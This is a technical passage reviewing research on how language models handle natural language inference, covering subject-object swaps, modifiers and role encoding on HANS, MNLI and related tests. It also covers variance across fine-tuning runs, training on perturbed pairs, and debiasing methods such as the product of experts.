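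The most direct evidence comes from 368 pairs that none of the models can have seen, because the premises are sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the test group wrote most of the hypotheses, some following MNLI's instructions and examples and others avoiding known cues such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept those whose labels matched the intended one. This left 168 pairs in MNLI's style, 148 without the cues, and 52 from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

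| What remains of the sentences | MNLI-style pairs | Pairs without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% kept | 37–57% kept |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% kept | 62–74% kept |

When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the other pairs. When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested kept less on the MNLI-style pairs. Memorization can't explain either result, because there was nothing for the models to recall.

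The new pairs may exaggerate the effect, however. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style pairs and 54.3% on MNLI, so the imitations contain stronger cues than the original. Hypotheses written by language models are known to have this problem, as the section on clues describes. The pairs without cues also have longer hypotheses, which could affect how much survives the damage.

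Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge the difference in length and other limitations. Most of the new pairs have only one volunteer's label, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The search for 13-word stretches finds only verbatim copies, samples two stretches per sentence or passage, and covers the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of the models they tested. The training data for the other models are unavailable, so those models may have memorised MNLI. The study used one prompt per task and only English data.

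A model that still performs well on damaged input isn't always relying on shortcuts. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions, five of the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence passages. The questions themselves contained few clues, so the models most likely knew the answers from their general training.

All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the undamaged new pairs without cues, which suggests that they can draw the inferences. A high MNLI score doesn't show whether a model has this ability or relies on cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recommend publishing a hypothesis-only analysis with any such result and, where possible, testing on pairs written after the model's training data were collected.

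## How pretrained and large language models do on swaps and modifiers

In 2019 McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on HANS. BERT's accuracy on the 1,000 subject-object swaps was 0%, although its large-scale pretraining had made it the obvious candidate to do better than the seven models of 2018.

BERT made some use of word order. It got 39% right on a HANS template that pairs "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with "The actor saw the doctor", while the Decomposable Attention Model and ESIM scored near zero. Other researchers had found that the same pretrained BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed much of the failure to MNLI, which has few pairs that penalise the word-overlap heuristic. They thought the models' designs might also have contributed, since SPINN,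 which takes parse trees as input, did better than ESIM on some templates after training on the same data.

### One hundred copies of BERT

That 0% came from one trained model. In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same pairs. The copies differed only in the order of the training pairs and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

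| Test | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | under 0.5 |
| HANS swaps | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| HANS, extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| HANS, relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| HANS, conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| HANS, passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

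*The HANS rows cover the five templates with full word overlap whose correct label is non-entailment.*

On MNLI, pairs of copies agree on 93% of the labels on average. But on swaps, one copy gets every example wrong and another gets two thirds right.

For anyone who tests a single model, this is a much bigger problem than the size of the test set. With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy of 19%, the choice of pairs contributes a standard error of about 1.2 points. The choice of training run contributes 17. If two laboratories each fine-tune BERT once, the difference between their swap scores has a standard deviation of

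$$\sqrt{17^2 + 17^2} \approx 24 \text{ points}$$

even though they tested the same model. A new architecture or training method that beats BERT by 20 points, one run against one run, may have done nothing at all. Averaging over $k$ runs reduces the standard error to $17/\sqrt{k}$, which is still 5.4 points with ten runs. Picking the run with the best MNLI score is unlikely to help either, since only 1.2 points separate the best from the worst.

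Even the best copy's 66% isn't impressive, since picking one of the three labels at random scores 67% on these swaps.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the weights fit MNLI about equally well, and that small accidents determine which one training reaches. The table partly supports this, because the copies differ most on templates that have few counterparts in MNLI. But the explanation is incomplete, because practically every run mislabelled the passives and 526 of the 9,815 MNLI development pairs. One of those pairs is close to a natural swap. In the premise, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle. The hypothesis exchanges the two horses, and all 100 copies mislabelled the pair.

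Without special countermeasures in training, fine-tuned models of this size still do badly. The plain BERT baseline in *UNMASK* (2026) scores 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the table's five templates combined, with a spread of almost ten points. RoBERTa also has trouble when every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. For *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025), Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues wrote 100 premises like "The girl who greets the dog laughs" and paired each with "The girl laughs" and "The dog laughs". A fine-tuned RoBERTa got 65.5% of the 200 pairs right, where always answering "entailment" would score 50%. The same model scored 98.9% on a sample of easy SNLI pairs and 83.1% on a sample of hard ones.

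They also tested GPT-4o indirectly on these 200 pairs. An image generator drew the premise, and GPT-4o judged the hypothesis from the picture. It got 85% right, and most of the errors they examined came from the pictures. Often the generator had drawn both the girl and the dog laughing, an error similar to attaching a modifier to the wrong noun. The 85% is therefore a poor measure of how GPT-4o handles the sentences themselves.

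### Prompted models on HANS and PAWS

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) compares fine-tuned BERT with prompted GPT-4o. BERT averaged 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS over ten runs. GPT-4o, prompted without solved examples, scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS.

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, tested five models on HANS and PAWS. Each prompt included eight solved examples, taken from SNLI for HANS and from Quora question pairs for PAWS. They drew up to 500 test pairs and repeated everything four times with different examples and test pairs. They also varied whether the model gave only a label, explained one label before answering, or made a case for every possible label before choosing.

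| Model | HANS: label only | HANS: one explanation | HANS: all labels explained | PAWS: label only | PAWS: one explanation | PAWS: all labels explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 86.4 | 88.9 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1 | 78.3 | 85.4 | 58.1 | 56.3 | 66.4 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 81.0 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 75.9 |
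| DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion) | 74.7 | 78.5 | 81.7 | 48.6 | 46.6 | 42.0 |

*Accuracy in percent.*

Writing explanations changed the scores of the two strongest models on HANS by about two points or less, which is no more than the variation between repetitions. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained twelve points. But making a case for every label lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs for four of the five models.

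DeepSeek-R1 is the only one of the five models that was trained to reason at length before answering. When it gives only a label, it scores 13 points below GPT-4o on HANS. But the version tested is small and got only 60% of ordinary SNLI pairs right in the same setting, so its scores provide little evidence about whether reasoning helps with swaps.

The PAWS scores are surprisingly low. A program that always answers "not a paraphrase" scores about 56% on PAWS's Wikipedia pairs and 69% on its Quora pairs, so GPT-4o's 65% is mediocre by either standard. The eight solved examples may be partly responsible. Ordinary Quora questions that share most of their words are often duplicates, and examples labelled by that loose standard could push a model towards "yes" on sentences that differ only in word order. Rerunning the models with PAWS examples in the prompt would be an easy way to test this.

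**What a HANS score implies about swaps.** Very little, unfortunately. Half of the 30,000 HANS pairs are entailments, which the word-overlap heuristic gets right. If $x$ is a model's accuracy on the entailments and $y$ its accuracy on the rest, the overall accuracy is

$$a = \frac{x + y}{2}$$

GPT-4o's overall accuracy is $a = 0.82$, and its accuracy on entailment pairs, $x$, is at most 1, so its accuracy on non-entailment pairs, $y$, is at least 0.64. It could therefore have made up to 5,400 errors on the 15,000 non-entailment pairs. Only 1,000 of those pairs are swaps, so it could have got all of them right or all of them wrong. The problem is worse in Honda and Oka's samples, because 500 random HANS pairs contain only about 17 swaps.

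One more number would help a good deal. If $e$ is the share of all pairs that the model labels entailment, then

$$e = \frac{x + (1 - y)}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = a - e + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Min and colleagues report that their fine-tuned BERT answered "entailment" on 94.7% of the examples, which gives $y = 0.52 - 0.947 + 0.5 = 0.073$. Its overall score of 52% therefore came from answering "entailment" nearly all the time rather than from random guessing, and it got only 7% of the difficult half right.

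They also found that a HANS score can rise because a model answers "non-entailment" more often. When they gave GPT-4o each sentence together with its Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph that marks explicitly who does what to whom, its accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. The graphs made small differences between sentences easier to notice, and GPT-4o became more likely to give that answer whether or not the differences mattered. A swap test without control pairs would have shown only the improvement, which could be mistaken for less confusion about roles.

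Neither study used the swap set or the modifier set, and the models in both date from 2024 and early 2025. The 93% entailment rate of the 2018 models does not indicate how a leading model from late 2026 would perform on the same captions.

### Asking who did it

A more recent test suggests that larger models have little trouble with roles in simple sentences. *ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tests models that process both images and text, but one part uses text alone. The model reads a sentence about a man in red and a man in blue, such as "Blue is pushed by red" (simplified here), and identifies which man is pushing by answering only "A" or "B". Each question appears twice, with the options in reverse order the second time, so a preference for one letter doesn't help.

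The English sentences are passives that mention the person acted on first. A model that takes the first person mentioned to be the one acting gets them all wrong. Three models with 32 to 38 billion parameters scored 100%. The five smaller ones were all over the place:

| Model | English passives answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B | 100% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 87.5% |
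| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 77.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.7% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 11.4% |

Guessing would score 50% on average. InternVL3.5-8B got 8 of 22 sentences right (36.4%), which could easily be chance, but Qwen3-VL-8B's 16.7% is too low to be chance. Qwen mostly chose the first person mentioned, the same kind of error that BERT made on the HANS passives. MiniCPM-V-4.5's score is harder to interpret because, for this model, Abtahi and Maksud also counted a sentence as wrong when it gave conflicting answers to the two versions of the question.

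Each model was tested on only 22 or 24 sentences. The Wilson interval for a perfect score on 24 independent questions starts at 86%, and these questions aren't independent because they repeat a dozen actions with the colours exchanged. The results also depend on the language. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was perfect in English but scored 36.4% on German sentences with the same roles. Abtahi and Maksud also tested three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which are closer to the leading models, and describe their scores as generally high with some variation between languages.

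Model size doesn't fully explain the low scores. Qwen3-VL-8B did much better at judging whether an English passive sentence matched a picture, a task that also depends on who is pushing whom. It could evidently work out the roles in a passive sentence in one setting but not in another.

A perfect score on this question doesn't guarantee a good score on swaps, either. The question has no hypothesis that repeats the premise's words, so the word-overlap heuristic can't apply. A model could identify the pusher every time and still answer "entailment" for a swapped sentence because it repeats those words. The easiest way to check would be to give the same model both tasks on the same sentences.

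### What the models encode about roles

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* reports experiments from 2025 that examine the numbers inside the models instead of asking them questions. The researchers reasoned that a prompt tests several things at once, including whether the model can interpret the question. They used four models trained only to predict words: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion).

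In the first experiment, they took 94 sentences like "The lawyer saved the author" and compared each with two others:

- **Same roles, different grammar:** "The author was saved by the lawyer."
- **Opposite roles, same grammar:** "The author saved the lawyer."

They extracted a vector for each sentence from the model's last layer, then measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction. In all four models, the swapped sentence was usually closer to the original than the passive was. When 117 people rated how similar the sentences were, they usually rated the passive as closer.

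The vectors may still encode the roles despite this result. The passive also adds "was" and "by" and changes the word order, so a vector that encodes grammar, length and vocabulary along with the roles will move a long way. The second experiment therefore searched the vectors for the roles.

It used 1,200 sentences about giving, in twelve constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". The researchers trained a simple classifier to decide, from the vectors of two sentences, whether the giver and the receiver were the same in both. They trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible pairs of test constructions. Testing on unseen constructions rules out tricks such as checking for the word "by".

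With the vectors as input, accuracy was mostly below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The best layer was in GPT-2, but its accuracy ranged from 99.5% to 32% depending on which constructions the researchers had held out, so what the classifier learned from that layer didn't reliably generalize to constructions it hadn't seen.

An attention head is a component that sets how much each word's vector draws on every other word, and BERT has 144 of them. The classifier reached 79% using one head's weights, and its score changed little from simple to complicated sentences. In most constructions, this head's weight from the verb to the giver was higher than its weight from the verb to the receiver, wherever the two appeared in the sentence. The researchers analysed heads only in BERT because the other three models let a word draw only on earlier words.

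BERT can thus extract who did what to whom before any fine-tuning. Yet copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI got an average of 19% of the HANS swaps right, so having the information in the network isn't enough for a correct answer.

Inferring wrong answers from weak encoding is just as risky. Vector similarity reflects everything the model encodes, so a difference that has little effect on it can still decide the output. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, showed this for words with two meanings. They compared, for example, the vector for "bank" in a sentence about money with its vector in a sentence about a river. In three models of up to 32 billion parameters, the two vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and became more alike towards the end, but the models' next-word predictions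 differed most in the last layers.

To check that the late vectors still mattered, they copied the vector from one sentence into the model's processing of the other. The predictions shifted to fit the sentence the vector came from. So the model was still using the meaning of "bank", although it would have seemed to be fading if judged by a similarity score.

Scott and colleagues used reversed sentences, such as a cat chasing a mouse and a mouse chasing a cat, only as a comparison for distances between vectors, and didn't test whether roles behave the same way as word meanings. But the 2025 experiments measured similarity mainly in the last layer, where this effect is strongest, so their first result in particular is weak evidence that a model would answer a question about roles incorrectly. The layer also matters because early layers mostly reflect which words are present, while order counts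 for more in later layers, according to *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026).

### Adjectives

For modifiers, the closest recent work is *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, from March 2026, which also compares models' answers with their internal vectors. It covers twelve open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families. Each family contributes a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and a larger model. There are three tasks:

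- **Add-One**, the set of inserted adjectives described earlier, in which the model decides whether one sentence entails the other.
- **PLANE**, the test with the small elephant, which asks whether an adjective carries over to a broader category.
- **COMPCOMB**, 45 handmade items that test whether a model is misled by spelling. Asked whether "trenchcoat" or "turncoat" is closer to "coat", it should choose the trenchcoat.

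On Add-One, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 falls from 78% to 18% after instruction training, and Gemma 2 falls from 78% to 30%. On PLANE, all twelve models score between 33% and 43%. On COMPCOMB, scores range from 45% to 96%, and the larger model does worse than the base model in every family. The researchers conclude that neither size nor instruction training reliably improves how models combine adjectives with nouns.

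A simpler explanation covers much of this. The scores for the first two tasks are weighted F1, which computes a score for each label from precision and recall and averages them by how common the labels are. Suppose a model always gives the same answer, and that answer is correct for a share $p$ of the items. Its precision for that label is $p$, its recall is 1, and its score for the other label is 0, so

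$$F1_{\text{weighted}} = p \times \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

Always giving the same answer scores 33.33% when both labels are equally common, and five of the twelve models score exactly that on PLANE. On Add-One, where about 85% of the pairs are non-entailments, always answering "non-entailment" scores about 78%, and always answering "entailment" scores about 4%. Three models score exactly 78.49% there, and two more are within a point of that. The drop from 78% to 18% therefore looks like a model that switched from mostly answering "non-entailment" to mostly answering "entailment" after instruction training, and it may have been equally bad at the task both times.

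The internal vectors gave steadier results. The researchers took vectors from every fifth layer and trained a linear classifier on them to predict the correct label for Add-One and PLANE. The classifier did better than chance across models and layers, usually performing best in the middle layers, and instruction training hardly affected its performance. The researchers describe this as a gap between what models encode and how they use it.

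There probably is such a gap, as there was for BERT and the swaps, but the comparison favours the classifier, which learned from labelled examples while the models had only the prompt. Labelled examples are a large advantage on Add-One, where the lookup rule described earlier scores 92% without combining word meanings. A classifier that only recognised the adjective from the vector would also beat chance. The researchers note that they didn't test whether the models use the encoded information when they answer.

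None of the three tasks moves an adjective from one noun to another, so a model's results on them don't show whether it can distinguish "A yellow cat sits in dry grass" from "A cat sits in dry yellow grass."

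## What training on perturbed pairs fixes

A model may fail on swaps because its design can't distinguish the original sentence from the swapped one, or because its training data had no pairs in which the difference mattered. Adding such pairs to the training data helps show which. If the model still fails, its design is probably at fault. If it succeeds, its design can distinguish the sentences, but the model may have learned something much narrower than how to tell who did what to whom.

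### Two models that learn the difference and one that cannot

Kim and colleagues trained three models on SNLI alone, then on SNLI plus their ordinary passives and passive reversals. The models were the Decomposable Attention Model, ESIM, and a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's first GPT model.

| Model | SNLI | Ordinary passives | Passive reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.6% → 85.2% | 83.0% → 73.3% | 1.1% → 50.4% |
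| ESIM | 87.9% → 87.8% | 80.8% → 86.7% | 1.4% → 98.3% |
| GPT | 89.8% → 89.5% | 84.3% → 89.2% | 5.4% → 99.2% |

The Decomposable Attention Model ignores word order, so whenever it gets a reversal right, it gets the matching ordinary passive wrong. After training on perturbed pairs, it got 356 more reversals right on the test set but a net 225 fewer ordinary passives, and more training data of this kind wouldn't help.

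ESIM and GPT clearly can use word order, and learning to do so hardly changed their SNLI accuracy. It is less clear what they learned, because the hypothesis-only classifier described earlier got 96% of the passive reversals right. A model can therefore score nearly as well as ESIM by recognising implausible hypotheses, such as a hat wearing a man, without using the premise.

Swapped names are a better test, because the same kind of classifier got only 16% of them right. After training on FEVER with these swaps added, ESIM went from 2 correct answers out of 69 to 43, GPT from none to 52, and the Decomposable Attention Model from 3 to 10. So ESIM and GPT learned to compare the hypothesis with the premise, though not reliably.

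The scores on names may be lower partly because the training data included only 3,154 swaps, less than 1% of the total. Kim and colleagues also built a much larger set, with 143,053 training examples, by inserting random birth and death dates into a premise and asking about one of them. Half of its contradictions swap the two dates. ESIM rose from 31% to 97% on this set and GPT from 30% to 99%, while the Decomposable Attention Model reached 47%. More examples probably helped, but dates in a fixed format are also easier to learn than names in free text.

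Dasgupta and colleagues ran a similar experiment with InferSent, trying two ways of adding 40,000 training pairs from their Comparisons dataset.

| Training | SNLI | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 84.84% | 45.36% |
| SNLI first, then Comparisons alone | 56.37% | 99.8% |
| Both together, from scratch | 84.96% | 99.55% |

*For the last figure, the paper's text has 99.55% and its table 100%.*

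Training on the new pairs alone made InferSent lose much of what it had learned from SNLI. Mixing the two datasets avoided this with no downside, so anyone who adds perturbed pairs should mix them with the original data.

InferSent's 99.8% on Comparisons is better evidence than ESIM's 98.3% on passive reversals, because neither a fixed answer nor a model that ignores word order can exceed 50% on Comparisons. But the test pairs put new combinations of nouns and adjectives into familiar sentence patterns. InferSent learned how "more than" and "less than" work, but it may not have learned anything about a verb like "pull".

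### Training on swaps and testing on adjectives

Nie and colleagues tested whether training on one kind of perturbed pair improves predictions on another. They retrained ESIM on SNLI with 20,000 subject-object swaps added in each epoch, then did the same with modifier pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs ESIM labeled entailment / contradiction / neutral.

| Added to the training data | Swap set (correct: contradiction) | Modifier set (correct: neutral) |
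|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4 / 2.1 / 1.5 | 85.6 / 9.6 / 4.8 |
| Swaps | 0.9 / 99.1 / 0.0 | 66.7 / 26.9 / 6.5 |
| Modifier pairs | 73.1 / 1.0 / 25.9 | 0.3 / 0.1 / 99.6 |

Swap training brought ESIM to 99.1% on swaps but left it at 6.5% on modifier pairs. Modifier training brought it to 99.6% on modifier pairs and lowered its score on swaps from 2.1% to 1.0%. Nie and colleagues conclude that success on one kind of pair doesn't generalise to the other, and that the training caused new errors.

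After swap training, ESIM's wrong "contradiction" answers on modifier pairs rose from 9.6% to 26.9%. After modifier training, its "neutral" answers on swaps rose from 1.5% to 25.9%. In both cases, ESIM applied the one label it had learned for rearranged captions to another kind of rearrangement. The 99.1% score, 15 points above the human readers' score, also suggests that ESIM had learned to give rearranged captions a single label.

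Still, training on one type of pair transfers partly to the other. If any answer except entailment counts as correct, swap training raises ESIM's score on modifier pairs from 14% to 33%, and modifier training raises its score on swaps from 4% to 27%. In a minority of cases, ESIM did learn that the same words don't guarantee entailment, but it then predicted the wrong non-entailment label.

### Two explanations for BERT's failure

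BERT makes the question harder, because its pretraining could have taught it English syntax before it ever saw an inference pair. Min and colleagues set out two hypotheses about why it nevertheless fails on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI:

- **Missed connection.** BERT extracts the relevant syntax from a sentence, but MNLI has too few examples to teach it that inference depends on syntax.
- **Representational inadequacy.** BERT's pretrained representations lack some of the syntax it needs.

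If BERT represents the relevant syntax but hasn't learned to use it for inference, retraining on a few examples of one construction should be enough, and the improvement should spread to other constructions. If BERT doesn't represent the syntax, it should need many examples of each construction. Both hypotheses can be true, for different parts of grammar.

Min and colleagues added inverted MNLI sentences to the MNLI training set and fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each amount. The baseline was the 100 copies of BERT described in the previous section. Average accuracy on the HANS swaps rose from 19% without inversions to 53% with 101 and 100% with 405, which is about 0.1% of the training set. Average accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The baseline copies varied widely, but chance variation doesn't explain an 81-point rise in an average over 15 runs.

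The inverted sentences also share little vocabulary or style with the HANS templates, so BERT wasn't simply memorising HANS-like sentences. Disrupting word order wasn't enough to improve HANS scores either, since they didn't rise in a control condition where Min and colleagues shuffled the words of the premise and hypothesis and assigned a random label.

The evidence so far favours the missed connection. In a later experiment, reported in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with the same graphs of who does what to whom that they gave GPT-4o. If BERT failed because it lacked this information, the graphs should have helped. Its HANS accuracy was 52% without the graphs, 47% with them as text and 49% with them as a separate input. The graphs came from an automatic parser and may have been hard for BERT to use, but this result would be expected if ordinary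 MNLI pairs give a model no reason to use the structure.

The other experiment involved no retraining. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) examines attention heads that help Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, link a word such as "who" to the place in the sentence where it belongs. Multiplying the output of these heads by 1.5 raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%, and multiplying it by 0.8 lowered accuracy to 51.6%. These changes are consistent with a model that has syntactic information but underuses it. However, the effect is tiny, and a slight shift towards predicting "non-entailment" could also produce it.

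### Grammar or a new shortcut?

The inversions also improved BERT's answers on other constructions, and Min and colleagues regard this as their main evidence for the missed connection. But BERT could instead have learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the shared words change order, because in the added pairs the words always change order and the label is always neutral.

HANS can separate the two explanations because it includes entailments where the order changes and non-entailments where it doesn't. The table gives the percentage of pairs that BERT labelled non-entailment for each of the ten templates with full word overlap. These percentages should be high in the first five rows and low in the last five.

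| Template | Shared words change order? | No inversions | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: non-entailment** | | | | |
| Swap | yes | 19 | 100 | 100 |
| Extra phrase | yes | 41 | 81 | 89 |
| Relative clause | yes | 33 | 77 | 83 |
| Conjunction | yes | 45 | 69 | 81 |
| Passive | no | 1 | 29 | 13 |
| **Correct: entailment** | | | | |
| Passive | yes | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Relative clause, reordered | yes | 2 | 26 | 24 |
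| Extra phrase | no | 0 | 15 | 14 |
| Relative clause | no | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Conjunction | no | 17 | 32 | 34 |

Relative clauses provide the best evidence that BERT uses grammar. "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" doesn't entail "The banker called the tourists", but "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" does entail "The judges saw the athlete". The words change order in both pairs, so a rule about word order alone can't explain why BERT, after training on 1,215 inversions, rejected 83% of the first kind and only 24% of the second.

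On passives, BERT behaves much more as if it had learned the shortcut. It rejected only 13% of pairs like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", where the shared words stay in order but the first sentence doesn't entail the second. It rejected 33% of pairs like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", where the order changes but the first sentence does entail the second. Before the extra training it accepted practically all of both kinds, so the inversions made it worse on passives.

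Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may not represent passives adequately and would need many more examples to learn how they work. But the attention head described in the previous section is some evidence that BERT already encodes part of this information. The inversions contain no passives, so they give BERT no examples of how to use it.

Adding passives to the training data didn't solve the problem either. With a set of 1,215 passive examples, BERT scored 1% on the non-entailed HANS passives, below the 13% it reached with inversions alone. The training examples have an active premise and a passive hypothesis, while HANS has the reverse, which might explain the low score.

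Training on inversions also lowered accuracy on the five entailment templates in the table, from 96% to 77% with either 405 or 1,215 inversions. With a mixed set of 405 inversions and passives, BERT got 92% of these entailments and 64% of the non-entailments right, an average of 78%. With inversions alone, it got 77% and 71% right, an average of 74%. The four-point difference in averages may not be real, because the mixed set had only five training runs. But one would expect adding control pairs to help, because some of the passives are entailments in which the words change order.

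### Withholding some of the templates

"Right for the Wrong Reasons", the paper that introduced HANS, tested the more direct approach of training on HANS-like pairs. It added 30,000 new pairs, generated from the same thirty templates, to MNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT and ESIM then scored 99–100% on every part of HANS. The Decomposable Attention Model reached 26% on the non-entailments with full word overlap, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. BERT's MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

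A model could get such scores by memorising thirty templates. The builders therefore repeated the training five times, leaving out six templates each time, and tested each model on the templates it hadn't seen. These are the results for six of them:

| Withheld template | Correct label | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | non-entailment | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Extra phrase | non-entailment | 0% | 96% | 97% |
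| Relative clause | non-entailment | 0% | 4% | 84% |
| Conjunction | non-entailment | 0% | 44% | 8% |
| Passive | non-entailment | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Passive | entailment | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ESIM classified every subject-object swap correctly without training on that template. It evidently generalized from the remaining templates, several of which also swap the participants' roles but add words to the premise.

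When the builders withheld the non-entailed passives from training, leaving only the entailed ones, BERT predicted "entailment" every time. When they withheld the entailed passives instead, it predicted "non-entailment" every time. BERT had learned to associate passive premises with whichever label they had in training. After training on both kinds, it got both right, so it could learn the distinction. Each construction in the training data should therefore occur with both labels.

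The full HANS-like training also helped BERT on another dataset, Comparisons. The builders tested it on pairs in which the hypothesis only rearranges the premise's words. Accuracy on contradictions rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones, such as one about a famous and arrogant cat and a dog with glasses. The builders suspect that length explains the gap, because most HANS sentences are short. If so, part of what BERT learned applies only to sentences that resemble those in HANS.

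### Why the lesson spread for BERT and not for ESIM

Nie and colleagues found no transfer from swaps to modifiers, while Min and colleagues found a good deal of transfer from swaps to relative clauses and extra phrases. At least four differences between the studies could explain this.

Scoring explains part of the gap in transfer between BERT and ESIM. HANS merges contradiction and neutral, so BERT only had to stop predicting "entailment". ESIM also had to predict the right one of the other two labels, and nothing in its training favored "neutral" for a moved adjective. With merged labels, ESIM shows some transfer too, but its 33% on modifier pairs is still far below BERT's 77% on relative clauses.

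Pretraining best explains the missed connection. BERT had learned a lot of syntax from unlabelled text, and a few hundred inversions could teach it where to apply that syntax. ESIM had to learn its syntax from SNLI, where knowing syntax seldom helps. But ESIM scored 100% on withheld swaps, so a model without BERT's pretraining can also generalise, at least between similar templates.

The constructions also differ in how similar they are to each other, and this probably matters most. Swaps, relative clauses and extra phrases all test who did what to whom, whereas modifier pairs test which noun an adjective describes. BERT also improved less when the constructions were less similar. On the HANS templates where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "The managers near the scientist shouted" and "The scientist shouted", accuracy on non-entailments rose only from 5% to 23%.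 On templates that depend on words like "unless" and "probably", it rose from 13% to 18%.

Nie and colleagues added 20,000 swaps per epoch, equal to nearly 4% of SNLI's training set, while 405 inversions were enough for BERT. Training on 20,000 examples with the same label strongly favors learning a special rule for rearranged captions.

An experiment could separate these explanations by adding 405 inversions to BERT's training data, testing it on the modifier set, and scoring its predictions with both two and three labels. If BERT still labels most of the pairs with moved adjectives "entailment", the difference between the constructions is the more likely explanation. Otherwise, pretraining or the smaller amount of added training data is more likely.

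### Changing the training instead of the data

Debiasing methods leave the training pairs as they are and change how much the model learns from each. A common one is the product of experts. Researchers first train a weak helper model that sees only known shortcuts, such as the amount of word overlap. During training they multiply its probabilities by those of the main model and rescale:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{main}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{helper}}(y \mid x)$$

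Suppose the helper gives a pair with high overlap a probability of 0.90 for entailment and 0.05 for each other label, and the main model gives all three labels equal probability. The normalized product is then 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If the correct label is entailment, the loss is $-\ln 0.90 = 0.11$, and the pair has little effect on the main model. If the correct label is contradiction, the loss is $-\ln 0.05 = 3.0$, and the effect is large. The researchers remove the helper at test time.

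*UNMASK* automates the search for shortcuts. GPT-4o proposes them as small programs, such as one that checks whether more than half of the words overlap, and a statistical filter keeps those that predict a label in MNLI. To test whether a trained model relies on a shortcut, the researchers edit it out of a pair without changing the correct label. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points on average. The study then compares debiasing methods that use these shortcuts, with three training runs each. Another method doesn't need the shortcuts and gives extra weight to pairs the model got wrong in a first round of training.

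| Training | BERT, overlap | BERT, all of HANS | RoBERTa, overlap | RoBERTa, all of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 74.5 ± 1.4 |
| Product of experts | 54.3 ± 18.9 | 63.8 ± 4.1 | 88.4 ± 2.9 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |
| Product of experts with group weights | 55.5 ± 18.5 | 65.0 ± 4.4 | 90.2 ± 3.4 | 78.6 ± 0.6 |
| Extra weight on errors | 34.2 ± 6.6 | 58.2 ± 2.1 | 74.3 ± 3.4 | 72.5 ± 0.3 |

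*Accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs. "Overlap" covers the five non-entailment templates with full word overlap.*

The product of experts helps BERT a lot on average, but lowers its MNLI score by about one point. Its three runs scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4% on the overlap templates, so the result of training a single debiased BERT is hard to predict. The improvement over ordinary training is large enough to hold despite this variation, but the two product methods differ by about one point, which is too little to rank them.

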